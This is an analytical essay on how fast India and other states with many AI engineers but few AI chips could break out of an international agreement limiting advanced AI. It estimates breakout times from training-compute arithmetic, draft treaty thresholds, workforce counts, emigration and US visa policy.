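# India and other states with many AI engineers and few AI chips: how fast could they break out of an AI agreement?

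## What AI breakout means and which states have engineers but few chips

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit advanced AI, usually centred on the United States and China, where developers train the most capable models. The value of such an agreement depends partly on how quickly a state that defies it could reach the forbidden capability. Other governments have time to notice and respond if this takes years, but may not if it takes weeks. India's position is hard to judge because it has one of the world's largest AI workforces but a very small share of the specialised chips that developers use to train AI models. Analysts will place it near the frontier if they count people and far behind if they count chips. Canada, Israel, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran raise versions of the same problem.

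### From uranium to AI

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. It commonly refers to the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Analysts often set that amount at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and estimate how fast the country's centrifuges could produce it from the existing stockpile. Iran's estimated breakout time was about two to three months before the interim deal of 2013. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened it to about twelve months by limiting centrifuges, enrichment levels and stockpiles. By June 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed those limits, estimates ranged from three to six months.

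Nuclear breakout time covers only the production of enough uranium for a bomb. Former US officials have said that the remaining work could take about a year. A short breakout time also doesn't show that a state plans to break out. Iran's shrank in 2019 and 2020, while the US State Department found no decision to build a weapon. India's AI breakout time would likewise measure its capacity and give no evidence of its intentions.

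An AI breakout is a state's attempt to build AI beyond what an agreement allows, whether or not the state signed it. Breakout time runs from the state's decision to break out until it reaches the prohibited capability. The response window is the time other states have between detecting the breakout and its success. If a breakout takes twelve months and foreign intelligence services discover it after ten, the response window is two months.

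Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two rivals, measures the window from the start of the secret advance, which makes his figures closer to breakout times. His condition for safety is still the useful one: the delay before detection plus the delay before a response takes effect must add up to less than the violator's catch-up time. In his worked example a follower starts six months behind and everyone's computing capacity doubles every six months. Catching up with the frozen leader takes the follower 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two. An inspectorate that needs ten months to find a violation would be in time at the start and too late a year on. (The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates for any real country.)

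The nuclear comparison fails in several ways. The standard calculation uses a fixed amount of fissile material, whereas nobody knows how much training makes an AI model dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that this uncertainty applies to its own limits. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. A state can also copy a method or download a model, which it cannot do with uranium.

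AI models already help researchers build their successors, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up enrichment of the other half. A forum post of September 2026, *AI breakout time*, makes this point and concludes that an AI pause should aim for a breakout time of two to three years, so that at least one year remains if the estimate is wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if states hold AI systems that can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power. For a state with few chips, this possibility affects any breakout estimate more than anything else.

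Supplier states can cut off AI chips more easily than centrifuges. Several countries can supply centrifuge parts, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

### Inputs and arithmetic

A breakout needs chips, electricity to run them, money, people who can train large models, and methods or existing models to copy. Chips built for AI calculations, called accelerators, are the easiest of these to count, and the usual unit is the H100-equivalent: any stock of accelerators expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. The amount of training follows from a short formula:

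training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Training compute comes out in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the figure Scher and colleagues use. Take 1,000 of them for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

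1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is roughly the amount of compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues put it at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and describe the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. The chips alone would cost around $31 million at the 2025 prices they give.

The result is sensitive to seemingly minor technical assumptions. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's peak speed, and a good team might reach 50% utilisation instead of 40%. Together, they make the same run two and a half times as fast.

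Skilled engineers affect the formula's result in two ways, although it has no separate term for people. They can raise utilisation, but never above 100%, and they can get more capability out of each operation, which has no such limit. Much of the disagreement about engineer-rich states is about the size of the second effect.

### The agreement a state would break

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably lead to catastrophe. Their November 2025 draft treaty is the most useful benchmark for breakout estimates because it contains numbers. No government has adopted it, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of what such an agreement could look like.

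The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join. The two countries would form its initial Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the monitoring. The limits on training depend on the amount of computation. The last column below applies the formula to the same 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft agreement | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach it |
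|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Above this, a state must report the run beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Above this, no further training of models that predate the agreement | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Above this, no training runs at all, apart from authorised exceptions | 29 days |

The exceptions cover uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The technical body could also tighten the limits as methods improve.

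The draft would also track chips to help enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each party would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, so violating the agreement with a small undeclared cluster would be slow. Monitors would track new chips from the factory onwards. By default, parties would approve chip sales to one another and deny sales to anyone outside the agreement. The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because a limit on computation alone would weaken every year as methods improved.

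Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement is vulnerable to breakout. It leaves existing chips intact under supervision, so a state that expelled the inspectors could start training quickly. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce. Breakout time therefore depends partly on the terms the treaty's drafters choose, as well as on the state that might break out.

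### Exceeding the cap and matching the frontier

How long India would need to break out depends on the target, and estimates use two very different ones. The first is exceeding an agreement's cap, for instance with a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The second is matching the frontier, which means building a model about as capable as the best in the world at the time.

Exceeding the cap is easy, since the table's 1,000 chips can do it in a month, and a cluster of that size may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they consider it unclear whether the services could locate ones of 1,000, and they expect serious difficulty below 100. The response window could quite possibly be zero. But the violator wouldn't gain much from one such run, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100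 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The cap is deliberately low to leave a buffer against better methods, so a state would breach the treaty well before its training runs became strategically significant.

If matching the frontier takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, the same 1,000 chips would need eight years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days, but Scher and colleagues consider a facility of that size hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw. The state would first have to obtain the chips and connect them to power, and other governments could be watching throughout.

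Nuclear analysts faced the same distinction. During the negotiations with Iran, Thielmann wrote for the Arms Control Association that defining breakout as having enough enriched uranium for one bomb was too narrow, and he asked negotiators to consider "effective breakout" as well. An estimate of the time needed to pass the cap resembles the narrow nuclear measure, while an estimate of the time needed to reach the frontier is closer to what governments fear. Neither estimate extends to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its distance from the present frontier is unknown.

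The frontier target also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under a pause it stands still, and a follower can approach it partly by diffusion, the progress it makes by absorbing methods and models that the leader has developed. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. It therefore works fast from far behind and fades near the end, where the follower has to rely on its own research. In the simplest form of his model, the time to catch a halted leader is

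T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up has u ≈ 3.9, which makes δ about 13%. Now cut its own research to a tenth and leave the gap and δ alone. The ratio u rises to 39, and the catch-up time to about 28 months, nowhere near the 120 one might expect. So weak domestic research delays a follower less than it seems, provided that it can keep copying. That proviso is generous to a state with few chips. Diffusion in the formula uses no computation, whereas a state that has read every published method must still train the model, unless it can get hold of the finished one.

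### A test for "many engineers, few chips"

A workable way to identify states with many AI engineers but few chips is to divide each state's share of the world's AI workers by its share of the world's AI compute, counted in H100-equivalents. A result of one means that workers and chips are in proportion. A state with 8% of the workers and 1% of the compute scores eight. States belong to the group if their score is many times higher than one.

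There's no natural cut-off for the ratio, but small ratios are unreliable because "AI worker" can be defined in many ways. A ratio of two can disappear when only people who have trained large models are counted, which is much less likely to happen with a ratio of ten. The test also needs a minimum number of engineers, or a country with fifty engineers and no chips would qualify. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a credible candidate needs at least the prospect of assembling a few hundred of them.

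Both shares are based on where engineers and chips are, not on who controls them. An engineer in Bengaluru who works for an American company counts toward India's share, though the chips she uses may be in Oregon. A company in a state with few chips can rent computing power abroad until someone cuts off its access.

This group differs from the "AI middle powers" of the governance literature. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses that label for places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy models. A rich state that bought many AI chips and hired foreigners to run them could qualify as a middle power, but it would not belong to this group. In a breakout, it would be short of its own engineers, whereas India would be short of chips.

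### Why outsiders matter to a deal between two great powers

Scher and colleagues think a deal between just the United States and China would gain only a little time, even if the two countries hold most of the chips and build the best models. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they expect the next closest actor to catch up, probably in a couple of years. The second figure is a guess, since they don't derive it or name the actor, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough, because any progress elsewhere narrows the gap once the leaders stop.

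A breakout may affect the parties to the agreement before it produces any dangerous model. In a November 2025 post on states outside the agreement, MIRI warns that if the parties see an outsider racing ahead and doubt they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and race too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that agreements relying on verification alone become unstable once key states believe a member could gain a decisive advantage from a short breach before anyone can respond. If an outsider would need a long time to break out, the parties have less reason for such fears, even if the outsider never signs.

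MIRI argues that so few researchers can advance the frontier that even a handful moving to a state outside the agreement could add disproportionately to its capability. States with many AI engineers are a particular worry because a country with a large AI workforce and a large diaspora is an obvious destination for these researchers. Parties to the agreement might also move forbidden research to such a country to escape inspection.

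MIRI proposes denying chips to states outside the agreement. It argues that without large numbers of chips, such a state could not finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time, and would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage through better methods. If MIRI is right, a state like India has a long breakout time however many engineers it has. But if good engineers can make up for missing chips faster than MIRI expects, the policy is weakest against states like India. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also allows for denial to fail, and bases the notice period for withdrawal on a hypothetical non-signatory that lags behind but obtains the chips anyway.

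Negotiators may still leave such states until late. MIRI says it is vital to include the countries that already have very large numbers of advanced chips. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a deal that would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. A state whose main asset is its engineers could fit neither description.

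The nuclear precedent for states that stay outside an agreement is not encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues credit it with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it might have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

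## How many people in India could build a frontier model

Counts of India's technology workers range from a few thousand to about eight million, depending on the skills required to be counted. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, gives the largest figure, 7.5 to 8 million technology services workers in 2023. Few of them have trained an AI model.

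The industry's own count of AI workers is much smaller but still very loose. AI Spectrum India, a trade publication, cites an estimate by the industry association NASSCOM and the consultancy Deloitte that India had about 650,000 skilled AI workers in 2022 and will have 1.25 million by 2027. At a steady growth rate, the figure would be about 960,000 in 2025. NASSCOM's members sell these workers' services, and its standards are too generous to help in estimating breakout time. SAPinsider reports that a July 2026 NASSCOM study rated nearly 70% of India's early-career technology workers "AI-proficient" and placed more than 90% in the top two of four levels.

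### Deep-learning specialists

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European policy research group Interface, uses a stricter definition. It identifies about 1.6 million AI workers worldwide from professional profiles that the company Revelio Labs had collected by September 2025. India has over 16% of them, or roughly 260,000 people. That is about a quarter of what the NASSCOM estimate implies for the same year.

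Interface sorts these workers into three tiers. Tier 0 workers are interested in AI, but their jobs don't directly involve it. Tier 1 workers are software developers and data scientists who use simpler statistical methods. Tier 2 workers develop, apply or research deep learning, which all current frontier models use. India has more tier 0 and tier 1 workers than any other country in the data. The United States has the most tier 2 workers, but its lead is shrinking.

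A range of 17,000 to 38,000 seems reasonable for India's tier 2 workforce, based on Interface's figures for Germany. Germany has more than 17,000 tier 2 workers, about 14.5% of its AI workforce. It comes fourth in absolute numbers, and Interface describes the United States and India as a "duopoly" in volume, so India probably has more than Germany. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025), which introduced the classification, ranks Germany sixth of 31 countries by the share of tier 2 workers and India last. If India's share is below Germany's, it has fewer than about 38,000. This upper bound is shaky because the remark about India's last place comes in a passage on migrants and may apply only to foreigners who work in India.

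Interface had a language model assign the tiers, and it was right on 80% of 100 test profiles. Interface argues that national totals are reliable despite errors about individuals, which would be true if the errors cancelled out, but in a small category they usually don't. Suppose 10% of a country's AI workers are tier 2 specialists, and the model's errors are split equally between the two wrong tiers. The model would correctly label 80% of the specialists, or 8% of the workforce. It would also mislabel 10% of everyone else as specialists, adding another 9%. The reported share would be 17%, and more than half of those people wouldn't be specialists. A country with a true share of 25% would have a reported share of 27.5%. Nobody has published the actual pattern of errors, but errors like these inflate the share most in countries with few specialists, and India is probably one of them.

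The LinkedIn profiles probably leave out few of India's deep-learning engineers. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, warns that LinkedIn covers less than 40% of India's workforce, but deep-learning engineers are far more likely to have a profile than farm workers or shopkeepers.

People who add "machine learning" to a profile after a short course inflate the count by more than specialists without profiles reduce it, and employers encourage the practice. LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India* reports that, according to LinkedIn, hiring of AI engineers in India grew 59.5% in a year, and much of the demand was for practical skills in deploying AI.

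China is a bigger gap in the data. Interface has little coverage of it, but mentions other research that puts the technology workforces of cities such as Beijing and Shanghai above 500,000. If China had as many AI workers as the rest of the world, India's share of AI workers would halve, from 16% to 8%, and so would its ratio of workers to chips, but the number of people in India who could build a frontier model wouldn't change.

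Tier 2 is still much too broad for that purpose. It includes engineers who adapt existing vision models to spot faulty parts on an assembly line and who may never have trained a language model.

### Authors, inventors and doctorates

Published work is harder to fake than a profile. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people outside China by visible output such as research papers, datasets and new models. In 2025 Zeki counted 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India and 220,520 in the United States. India ranks second among the 21 countries listed, just ahead of Germany.

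The ranking changes when only people with doctorates count. Multiplying each country's total by its share of PhD holders gives these figures:

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Share with a PhD | Approximate number of PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | 92,600 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | 17,600 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 25.8% | 12,500 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 36.6% | 11,500 |
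| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | 9,300 |

India drops from second to fifth among the 21 countries when only PhDs are counted. It has 9.6% of the authors and inventors but 4.8% of the PhDs. A third of its authors and inventors have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with an eighth in the United States.

A doctorate is a poor test of whether someone can train a large model. Good engineers in AI companies often don't have one, and many of the PhDs in Zeki's data work on subjects such as healthcare and bioinformatics. So 9,300 is neither a ceiling nor a floor. It does suggest that India's research base is thinner than its headcount, and patents point the same way: India accounted for 0.4% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, about 530 of them. (Patents depend heavily on national filing habits, so this is weaker evidence.)

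### How large a frontier team is

The teams that train large models are much smaller than any of these numbers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500 authors, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000.

Author lists are a rough guide to how many people it takes to build a model, since they can include people who contributed very little and leave out those who kept the data centre running. Company headcounts are a worse guide, because many of the thousands of people at frontier companies sell products, serve customers or work on something other than the next model.

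DeepSeek is the closest parallel to a breakout by a state with few chips, because such a state would need to build only one model rather than a dozen products. On that basis, 150 to 300 technical staff could probably carry out a competent training run with known methods. Keeping up with the frontier as it advances would take more, perhaps 500 to 1,000. Both ranges are judgements from a handful of cases, and either could be off by a factor of two.

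Within such a team, a core of perhaps 20 to 50 people needs experience of very large training runs. They choose the model's design from small trials and predict how it will behave at a hundred times the size. They also divide the work among thousands of chips and decide what to do when training becomes unstable. Supporting engineers collect and filter the data, build tests, replace failed hardware and write the software around the model. A good software company could supply most of these supporting engineers.

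The core team can't learn its work from reading alone. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and several leading companies no longer disclose their dataset sizes or training times. Newcomers have to rediscover what the papers omit, and a state with few chips loses a lot of time to each mistake. If the team finds on day 60 of a 100-day run that faulty data has spoiled the model from the start, it has lost two months of breakout time.

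### Whether India has enough of them

India has supporting engineers in abundance. Even the low estimate of 17,000 tier 2 workers is more than fifty times a team of 300.

Nobody has counted the people in India who have experience of very large training runs. AI Spectrum India writes of a "few thousand" who could anchor a domestic effort, but gives no source. Scher and colleagues guess that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier research, which allows a crude estimate. If the worldwide total is 10,000 and India's share matches its 4.8% share of PhDs, India has about 500 of them. Its real share is probably lower, because people acquire these skills mainly inside companies that train very large models. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models in 2025, and American and Chinese organisations dominated the list. If India's share is 1%, it has about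 100 such people.

If one in four of these people agreed to join, the state could recruit between 25 and 125 of them. The core team needs 20 to 50, so India probably has enough people for one team. At the low end of the recruitment range, it would have almost no reserve, and a few more refusals or departures could delay the whole project.

Many of the candidates also work for foreign employers. AI Spectrum India cites a count of 2,117 global capability centres, which are offices in India that do engineering or other work for a foreign parent company. They employ 2.36 million people, and the centres of Fortune 500 companies alone have an estimated 126,600 AI-related roles. An engineer in such an office may have prepared data for a frontier model without helping to train it, so her employer's name is weak evidence of what she can do.

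A government could afford the salaries. AI Spectrum India gives the average package of a machine-learning engineer in the United States as $200,000 a year. At that rate, 300 people would cost $60 million a year, about a quarter of the average annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme. Companies have offered some of the most sought-after researchers millions of dollars, but a state needs only a few dozen such people.

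### Why a larger workforce adds little

A state short of chips gains little from hiring more than a few hundred engineers. With 1,000 H100s, it takes 29 days to reach the draft treaty's cap whether the state employs 300 engineers or 30,000.

More researchers could look for better methods instead, but they need chips to test their ideas. With 1,000 chips, a team of 200 has five per person, while a team of 20,000 has one for every twenty people, so most of its members would be waiting for a turn. A larger team also needs more management, and the core would have to spend time training newcomers instead of working on the model.

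A big workforce makes success more likely, but it doesn't shorten the training run. The state can choose the best 300 people from a larger pool, replace those who leave, and run a second team on a different approach if it has the chips for one.

### Shortage at the top or strength in numbers

*The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, makes the best-known case that India's count of AI workers is misleading. Suri divides AI workers into researchers at the top, application developers and domain experts in the middle, and project managers and implementers at the bottom. He writes that, by most estimates, India's talent is predominantly in the bottom group. Many of its best students leave for graduate study and stay abroad, and employers complain that engineering graduates aren't ready for work.

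Suri describes three gaps, in talent, data and research. He says foreign platforms control much of what Indians produce online, while public data is scattered and badly labelled. The Indian start-up Sarvam could not find enough material in Indian languages, so it had to train on text generated by AI models. On research, Suri thinks the government has concentrated on chips and language models and neglected the institutions that produce new ideas. He proposes four to six well-funded research centres and 25 to 30 universities to train top researchers.

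Suri is asking how India can compete commercially, and some of his three gaps matter less for a breakout. A shortage of Hindi or Tamil text hurts a company that wants to serve Indian customers, but a state that wants a dangerous capability can use the same English text and computer code as everyone else. The research gap also matters less if the state copies known methods. The shortage of top researchers matters almost as much for a breakout as for commercial competition, because both depend on the same few dozen people.

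Interface, by contrast, considers absolute numbers particularly relevant to a country's ability to staff frontier labs, and argues in its 2025 study that companies can quickly retrain tier 1 workers for tier 2 roles. Some of Suri's own evidence supports this view. He notes that India has the world's second-largest developer community on the code-sharing site GitHub, and cites a forecast that it will overtake the American one by 2028.

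Both views can be right, since they concern different parts of the team. Retraining can turn good programmers into supporting engineers within months, and India could fill those roles several times over. Suri's universities could increase the number of researchers, but only over many years, which is too slow for a breakout already under way. Neither route provides experience of very large training runs, which engineers get by working on them. India can train these engineers at home only if it has the chips for such runs, so its chip shortage also limits the supply of the engineers it most needs.

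## What emigration takes from India's headcount, and how much could return

Tens of thousands of AI workers who trained in India now live abroad, and more leave every year. Many of those who stay work for foreign companies in global capability centres. An Indian government that wanted to break out of the agreement would care mainly about the few people in these groups who have worked on very large training runs, and about how quickly it could recruit them.

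### People who have already left

In 2019, 12% of the most elite AI researchers, roughly the top 2%, came from India, but almost none of them worked there, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The tracker covers researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, and counts the country of their first degree as their country of origin. In a wider group, roughly the top 20%, a fifth of the Indian researchers had stayed to work in India by 2022.

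A change in the sample may explain part of this improvement. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, up from 1,428 in 2019, and its acceptance rate rose from 21.6% to 25.6%. The 2022 group therefore probably includes more people whom foreign employers weren't competing for. The Indian group is also a small one to draw conclusions from. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that MacroPolo's 2019 sample had 675 researchers. Of these, 59% worked at US institutions, and 11% of that subgroup, or about 44 people, had first degrees from India.

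More recent data covers far more people at a much lower level of skill. Interface found that people with Indian first degrees made up 19.0% of AI workers in the United States in September 2025, up from 15.6% in April 2024. It puts the American AI workforce slightly above India's roughly 260,000, so the United States has about 50,000 AI workers who trained in India, equivalent to a fifth of India's AI workforce. The Indian-trained share also grew in the European Union, from 7.7% to 8.3%, and in the UAE.

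Most of the rise in the Indian share must have causes other than Chinese workers leaving the United States. The Chinese-trained share fell from 10.6% to 7.7% over the same months, which alone would have lifted the Indian share to only about 16.1%. The most likely other cause is that more Indians took AI jobs in the United States.

People who took their first degree in India are probably Indian by origin, because fewer than 0.5% of undergraduates there are foreign. But the degree is a poor guide to current citizenship, because some of the 50,000 have become Americans, whom India can no longer treat as its citizens.

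### How many leave each year

Stanford HAI reports a net flow of −16.9 for India's AI authors and inventors in 2025, the largest outflow among the 21 countries in the data. Net flow is arrivals minus departures, reported as a 12-month rolling average. Neither the report nor its appendix gives a unit, and press coverage such as ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) repeated the number without one.

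The chart's unit is almost certainly people per month. Every value is a whole number of twelfths (India's −16.92 is −203/12), as an average of twelve monthly headcounts would be. The 21 net flows also add up to almost exactly zero, as they should if most people who move go from one of these countries to another. Percentages of national pools of very different sizes wouldn't cancel out like that. So India lost about 203 people over the year, or 0.4% of its 50,460 AI authors and inventors. Canada lost 85, or 0.3% of its pool, so India's rate was not unusual.

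India used to lose far more people. The chart's vertical axis for India runs down to −350, while most other countries' axes stop at −40, so at its worst India was probably losing around 300 people a month, or well over 3,000 a year. The US net gain also shrank, from 324.6 people a month in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

Part of this collapse is probably an artefact. Zeki, which supplies the data, assumes that people still live at their last known address until they update their profiles, and Stanford HAI notes that they often do so late. Someone who moved to California in mid-2025 may still count as a resident of India. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 80% in a single year. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) reports much smaller falls in 2025, of 12% in international moves by AI workers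 worldwide and 19% in moves by people with doctorates. India's true loss for 2025 is therefore probably higher than 203. If India were still losing 3,000 a year, that would be 6% of its current pool.

Zeki's method may also miss the most important departures. It infers where people are from their employment history, so a student who leaves for an American doctorate straight after a first degree may never appear as an Indian emigrant.

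BCG, a consultancy, uses a much broader count. It estimates that 357,000 people with at least a bachelor's degree left India in 2025 and 132,000 arrived, which makes India the world's largest net exporter of skilled workers. BCG doesn't publish how many of them were AI workers. Worldwide, AI workers made up 9.5% of the skilled people who moved (315,000 of 3.3 million). If the same share applies to India, about 34,000 AI workers left and 13,000 arrived, a net loss of roughly 21,000.

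That is about a hundred times the Zeki figure, mostly because the two sources use different definitions. Zeki counts only people with visible research output. BCG counts anyone who lists at least one AI-related skill, and the skills it accepts include Apache Hadoop, an older tool for processing large datasets. Zeki's group is closer to the people a breakout would need, but it is still much too broad.

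According to ThePrint, Stanford HAI's report describes India as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent". India's outflow has probably shrunk, but neither Zeki nor BCG shows a net inflow.

### Why a small outflow can matter

Losing 200 of India's 260,000 AI workers would be trivial if they were typical, but the size of the loss depends on who leaves. Suppose that India has 300 people with experience of very large training runs, 29,700 other tier 2 (deep-learning) workers and 230,000 workers in the lower tiers. If a lower-tier worker has a weight of 1, a tier 2 worker 10, and someone with experience of very large runs 1,000, the whole workforce has a weight of 827,000.

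| Who leaves in a year | Share of headcount lost | Share of weighted workforce lost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people in proportion to the whole workforce | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 200 tier 2 workers | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| 170 tier 2 workers and 30 with experience of very large runs | 0.08% | 3.8% |

India loses fifty times as much in the last case as in the first, though a headcount would be the same in both. The weights are arbitrary, and a lower weight for the top group would shrink the gap, but no sensible set of weights would eliminate it.

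A breakout team needs a core of 20 to 50 experienced people, and perhaps one in four would agree to join. If India has 300 such people, losing 30 cuts the number of likely recruits from 75 to about 68, which would barely affect the project. If it has only 100, the same loss cuts the number from 25 to about 17, too few for even the smallest workable core.

However, few people with this experience can leave India, because few acquire it there. The typical loss is a 22-year-old with an excellent degree who leaves for an American university and learns to run large training jobs at an American company five or ten years later. If any dataset includes her when she leaves, it lists her as a new graduate.

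### Engineers in India who work for foreign companies

Engineers at global capability centres never emigrated, but their work belongs to a foreign parent company. The centres of Fortune 500 companies have an estimated 126,600 AI-related roles, which would be about half of India's 260,000 AI workers if they all met Interface's definition. The definitions probably differ, so the true share could be well above or below half.

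The centres are heavily concentrated in a handful of cities, so a government looking for engineers could do much of its recruiting there. Interface counts more than 880 centres in Bengaluru, along with over 207,000 AI professionals. That many professionals would be four-fifths of India's AI workforce, which is hard to believe given the large clusters Interface also describes in Hyderabad, Delhi and Pune. Its city count may use a looser definition.

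The centres are in India mainly because salaries are lower there. Interface cites a median salary of $12,000 a year for software professionals in India, compared with $131,450 in the United States. Foreign companies can therefore outbid most Indian employers while still paying far less than they would at home.

In a crisis, this group would be the quickest to recruit. They already live in India, most are citizens, and they could change employers within weeks. But a parent company could cut off their access to its code, models and data centres on the same day, leaving the state with only their knowledge of how a foreign company works. Most of them would also be engineers in supporting roles, whom India already has in abundance.

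### Is emigration a loss or a reserve?

People usually see emigration as simply a loss, because India pays to educate people and the United States gets the benefit. Emigration would hurt a breakout in two ways, by weakening India's own team and by strengthening the companies it is trying to catch.

The opposite view is that a state with few chips gains when its people train abroad. Emigrants can get experience of very large training runs that India can't provide, and some may bring it back. China has benefited in this way. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang describe its Kimi models as among the best that anyone can download.

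Suppose, as before, that 10,000 people worldwide have the skills for frontier research, and that half of them work in the United States. If 11% of that half trained in India, as in the NeurIPS sample, India's reserve would be about 550 people. If 19% did, as in Interface's data, it would be about 950. Both figures are larger than the 100 to 500 people with these skills whom India might have at home. The worldwide total is a guess, so the estimate of the reserve is good to an order of magnitude at best.

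A reserve is only useful if people come back, and the best evidence on that comes from China. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had studied in China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere. Fewer than 2% a year went back, even though the period included trade restrictions, espionage cases and pandemic travel bans, and Chinese companies were hiring aggressively.

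At the same rate, India could expect 9 to 16 returnees a year from a reserve of 550 to 950. That is too few to staff a core team of 20 to 50 during a one-year breakout, but five years would bring back 45 to 80 people. Not all of them would be available to the state. Of the ten who went back to China, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors.

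India's return rate could be lower than China's, because ambitious researchers had more to go back to in China, where several companies were training models near the frontier. But Indians are easier to push into leaving the United States. *Is America losing Indian talent?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how visa delays and green card backlogs are leading Indian professionals to reconsider staying. Many skilled Indians do go home. BCG infers that most of the 132,000 people who arrived in India in 2025 were returning Indians, because the largest numbers came from the United States, the United Kingdom, the UAE and Canada. India had more than one arrival for every three departures. That ratio is much higher than the Chinese study would suggest, but BCG's group consists mostly of ordinary graduates, who have less to give up by leaving.

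For a breakout, it is more accurate to view emigrants as a reserve. A few dozen returnees with the right experience would be worth more to the state than the thousands of supporting engineers it has lost, because it can replace those engineers from its own workforce. But the state can't count on the returnees arriving when it needs them.

### What American visa rules have changed

In 2024, Indians held more than 70% of H-1B visas, the main American work permit for skilled foreigners. In September 2025, the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B hires. According to Business Standard's *H-1B visa row*, the fee applies when a company brings in someone from outside the United States, but not when it hires a foreigner already there on another visa.

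In August 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed an additional fee of $103,265 on all petitions under the annual cap of 85,000 H-1B visas (Khaleej Times, *H-1B visa fee hike may accelerate shift of US tech jobs*, 2026). This version would also affect foreign graduates of American universities. It would come on top of a proposed fee for Optional Practical Training, the scheme that lets foreign students work after graduating (Hindustan Times, *For Indians in the US, two new $100,000 walls may be coming*, 2026). The H-1B proposal had not taken effect by late September (Ramesh, *Proposed $100,000 H-1B visa fee puts international graduates’ US careers at risk*, 2026).

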